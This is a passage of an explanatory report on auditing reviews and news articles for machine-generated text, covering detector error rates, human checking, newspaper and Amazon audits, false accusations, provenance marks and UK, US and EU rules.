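The cut-off matters too. Jabarian and Imas tuned it to each kind of text, which an auditor without labelled examples could not do. With a cut-off of 0.5 for all texts, OriginalityAI missed 16% of GPT-4.1's texts and 37% of Claude Opus 4's, while Pangram missed 1.3% and 2.2%.

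Jabarian and Imas suggest that an auditor should decide how many false alarms are acceptable, then set each detector's cut-off to stay under that limit. One detector, Pangram, still missed only about 1% of most models' texts when the limit was one false alarm per 10,000 human texts. But the study's collection contained only 1,992 human texts, too few to show whether a detector could keep to that limit on other texts.

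Software that rewrites machine-generated text to look human can defeat some detectors. After StealthGPT, one such program, reworded the texts, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories. OriginalityAI missed up to 21% of the shorter texts, and Pangram's performance barely changed.

In a newer test with more human texts, Desai and colleagues found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 97% of the fully machine-generated ones. Even allowing for chance, its false alarm rate on such human texts should be below about 0.03%. At these rates, if 1,000 of 10,000 texts were machine-generated, it would correctly flag about 970 and wrongly flag no more than three. However, one of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, and the collection contained no product reviews.

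General-purpose models are now cheaper than this specialist detector. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents of about 750 words, at standard prices, at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. The general models were less consistent on news published after their release. They flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles Pangram had labelled human as machine-written, depending on the model. Some of those could be machine-written articles that Pangram missed, since nobody knows for certain who wrote them.

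### Adding a person to check the detector

Having a person confirm each flag before the auditor acts on it helps only if that person can add information. Suppose the marketplace uses Pangram and asks an ordinary reader to check the roughly 104 reviews it flags. If the reader's errors are independent of Pangram's, the reader would confirm about 36 of the 100 correct flags and one or two of the false ones. The confirmed flags would still be 96% correct, but nearly two thirds of the machine-generated reviews would be back on the site.

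A reader who judged reviews as well as the freelance experts judged articles would confirm 92 of the correct flags and almost none of the false ones, so more than 99% of the confirmed flags would be correct. The gain would be smaller if the same formulaic human writing misled both the reader and the detector.

A detector's explanation could help a reader check its answer, but a plausible reason may be wrong. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before modern chatbots as proof that a person had written the text. On texts in which a model had written up a person's ideas, Opus normally judged the prose correctly 80% of the time, but only 35% of the time when it used this argument. A reader checking the explanation would find the date in the text and might accept the wrong conclusion.

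### Audits of newspapers and reviews

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on articles from 1,528 newspapers. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as machine-generated and 3.9% as mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather stories had the highest average score for likely AI use.

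To check for false alarms, Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers published before December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged five, or 0.1%. If it also caught 97% of the articles written with AI, the corrected share of such articles in the audit would be 9.3%, almost the same as the raw figure. The low false alarm rate makes this estimate far less sensitive to error than one based on human readers' judgments. However, the rate may differ for local news, which made up most of the audit, and some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker.

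A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of a sample of articles that Pangram had labelled human, but on only 78.4% of those Pangram had labelled machine-generated. Russell and colleagues think the two programs classify partly machine-written articles differently.

On review sites, false alarms can be as common as machine-generated texts. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, ran the detector ZeroGPT on 124,513 Amazon reviews of cameras and related products and 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants. On Amazon, the share flagged rose from about 3% before ChatGPT's release to about 6% in 2023. On Yelp, it rose from about 1.5% to a peak of 3.5%, then fell to about 2.5%.

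The flags from before ChatGPT were probably nearly all false alarms, so at least half of the Amazon flags in 2023 may have been false too. The corrected share on Amazon would be about 3% if ZeroGPT caught every machine-generated review, and about 6% if it caught only half. Knight and colleagues did not measure how many machine-generated reviews ZeroGPT missed on either site, so their data are better evidence that the share rose than of how large it was. They also left out reviews too short for the detector, including 23% of those on Yelp, and their figures are three years old.

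### What happens when readers audit without being asked

Shoppers sometimes use reviews to accuse a book of being machine-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model identified 38 of the reviews, or 4.4%, as making this accusation, although two of those did not mention AI.

Accusations of machine writing appeared in 35% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI, but in less than 6% of those in each of seven other categories. There may be more machine-written books about AI, but readers may also be quicker to suspect a machine when a book's subject has already made them think about AI. Among reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow, 13% of those for books on AI-related subjects also blamed AI, compared with 4% for books on history, gardening and self-help.

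Seven of the 36 genuine accusations gave no evidence, and 15 relied mainly on the book's style or shallow content. Two were certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. A few reviewers had better evidence. Three said the author did not seem to exist, and four pointed to signs of AI in the product itself, such as generated pictures.

An auditor could use reviews that accuse a book of being machine-written to decide which books to investigate. At least two reviewers accused each of eight books, and for four of these they also cited evidence such as an untraceable author or generated images. Agreement alone would be weak evidence, since several readers may dislike the same formulaic style. The book with the most accusations had an average rating of 4.1 stars, so an auditor who looked only at average ratings would have missed them.

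### Checking truth and quality

Russell and colleagues also checked 100 newspaper articles that Pangram had labelled machine-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found invented or incorrect claims in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Typical errors included made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. People could do this task well because they were checking whether claims were true, not guessing who wrote them.

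An editor who checked only the flagged articles would still miss most of the errors. If these rates hold for the whole collection, 1,000 newspaper articles would include about 52 machine-generated ones, 21 of them with an error, and about 909 human-written ones, 45 of them with an error. A machine-generated article is much more likely to contain an error, but human-written articles are so much more common that they account for more of the faulty ones. The sample had only 100 articles in each group, so the figure of 45 could be as low as about 20 or as high as 100.

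Suspicion about authorship can also distort judgements of quality. Knight and colleagues showed people reviews labelled, truly or falsely, as written by a person or an AI. People rated reviews labelled as AI-written less useful and persuasive, whoever had really written them. Among reviews labelled as human-written, they rated the machine-written ones as highly as the human ones. An auditor who wants a fair assessment of quality should therefore not tell readers who wrote each text, or ask them to guess before they rate it.

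In another experiment, the penalty for AI largely disappeared when people read that a review described a verified experience. The readers apparently minded machine-written prose less than the possibility that nobody had visited the place. So a marketplace that deletes reviews based only on their style may remove some that its customers would accept.

### Texts with more than one author

Pangram classified 43% of the articles it flagged in the newspaper audit as mixed. The mixed label can't show whether a reporter used a model to fix the grammar or to write half the story. One article that Pangram labelled human contained a quotation that appeared to be machine-generated, and the person quoted had probably sent it to the reporter that way.

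The answer may depend on how much machine-written text a document can contain before it counts as machine-generated. Dycke and colleagues point out that a detector for whole documents needs such a threshold, and that researchers often don't give one. A document in which a model wrote 30% of the words is machine-generated under a threshold of 20% but human-written under a threshold of 50%. A policy may also depend on what the writer asked the model to do, which can't be seen in the finished text.

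Detectors differ in how they treat light editing. Some texts used by Desai and colleagues count as machine-written even though a model changed only about 2% of the words, while Pangram requires more editing before it labels a text AI-assisted. Claude Fable 5.2 labelled 96.5% of fully machine-generated prose as AI, compared with 81% of prose in which a model had written, rewritten or polished a person's ideas.

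Counting "mixed" labels as proof of AI use also raises the risk of false accusations. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled university application essays from before ChatGPT as AI. Counting "mixed" labels as AI and accepting less confident answers raised GPTZero's false alarm rate about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher when "mixed" labels counted.

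### The cost of a false accusation

How certain an auditor needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one false accusation is as harmful as missing 20 machine-generated reviews, the auditor should flag a review only when the odds that it is machine-generated are more than 20 to 1. When 10% of reviews are machine-generated, reaching those odds requires a detection rate more than 180 times the false alarm rate.

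The ratio is 1.05 for ordinary readers of product reviews and 28 for an individual freelance expert on articles. For automated detectors on Amazon reviews, it is 41 for GPTZero, 58 for OriginalityAI and 199 for Pangram. If only 1% of reviews were machine-generated, the required ratio would be 1,980, and none of the three detectors would reach it.

An accusation of using AI can do a named author serious and public harm. In May 2026 people accused the writer who later won the overall Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for relying on the answer. The writer was cleared of misconduct before winning. In October the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using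 AI, and the case had no conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues described it.

Lancaster University, which runs the public quiz on hotel reviews, warns against using an individual's score or the clues readers mention to decide whether someone used AI. It is reasonable to ask about a flagged text or request evidence, even when the flag is too weak to justify a penalty.

### Evidence from outside the text

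Knowing whether a reviewer bought the product is often more useful than knowing whether a machine wrote the review. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy purchase verification. A purchase record makes it harder to post thousands of reviews from customers who do not exist, but it cannot show that a buyer wrote the review without help or that the seller did not pay for it. Because readers trust verified experiences so much, a false verification badge could make a dishonest review more persuasive.

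News editors can ask for interview notes, recordings, documents and the names of sources. They can also check whether the reporter exists. Russell and colleagues found a newspaper, the Argonaut, whose articles were all machine-generated and whose staff they could not trace.

Logs of the writing process, such as those Dycke and colleagues kept, can show the origin of each part of a text, which the finished text cannot. Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use. Published articles currently rarely disclose it. Of 200 flagged articles they examined, each from a different newspaper, only seven disclosed AI use.

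Provenance marks would put some of this information into the text or the file itself. A developer can make a model slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern, which a program with the key can detect. Finding the pattern is good evidence that the model produced the text, but text without it may still be machine-written, because another model may not use such marks and rewriting can remove them. A short review may also have too few words to carry a clear pattern.

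### What the law requires

British law concerns whether a review is genuine, not simply whether a machine wrote it. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits practices involving fake reviews. According to Lancaster University's summary, businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake reviews and those that hide a payment or other incentive. An audit that looked only for machine-generated text would miss reviews written by paid humans and could remove reviews by honest customers who had used a chatbot. If human readers perform no better than chance, using them to check reviews would add little to a company's legal defence.

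The Competition and Markets Authority can impose fines under the Act. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the regulator had opened 20 investigations by October 2026. Since April it had settled seven cases and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. These figures cover consumer protection in general, including airlines and car parks, not only reviews.

In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 bans businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews attributed to people who do not exist or who never used the product. The ban covers such reviews when they are machine-generated, but does not forbid a real customer from using a model to describe a real experience. The rule places no general duty on websites that merely host reviews to find fakes, so it requires less of them than British law does.

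The EU's AI Act requires developers to mark machine-generated text in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes such text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that relies on this exception needs an editor who will answer for the article, whether or not that editor could have recognised it as machine-written.
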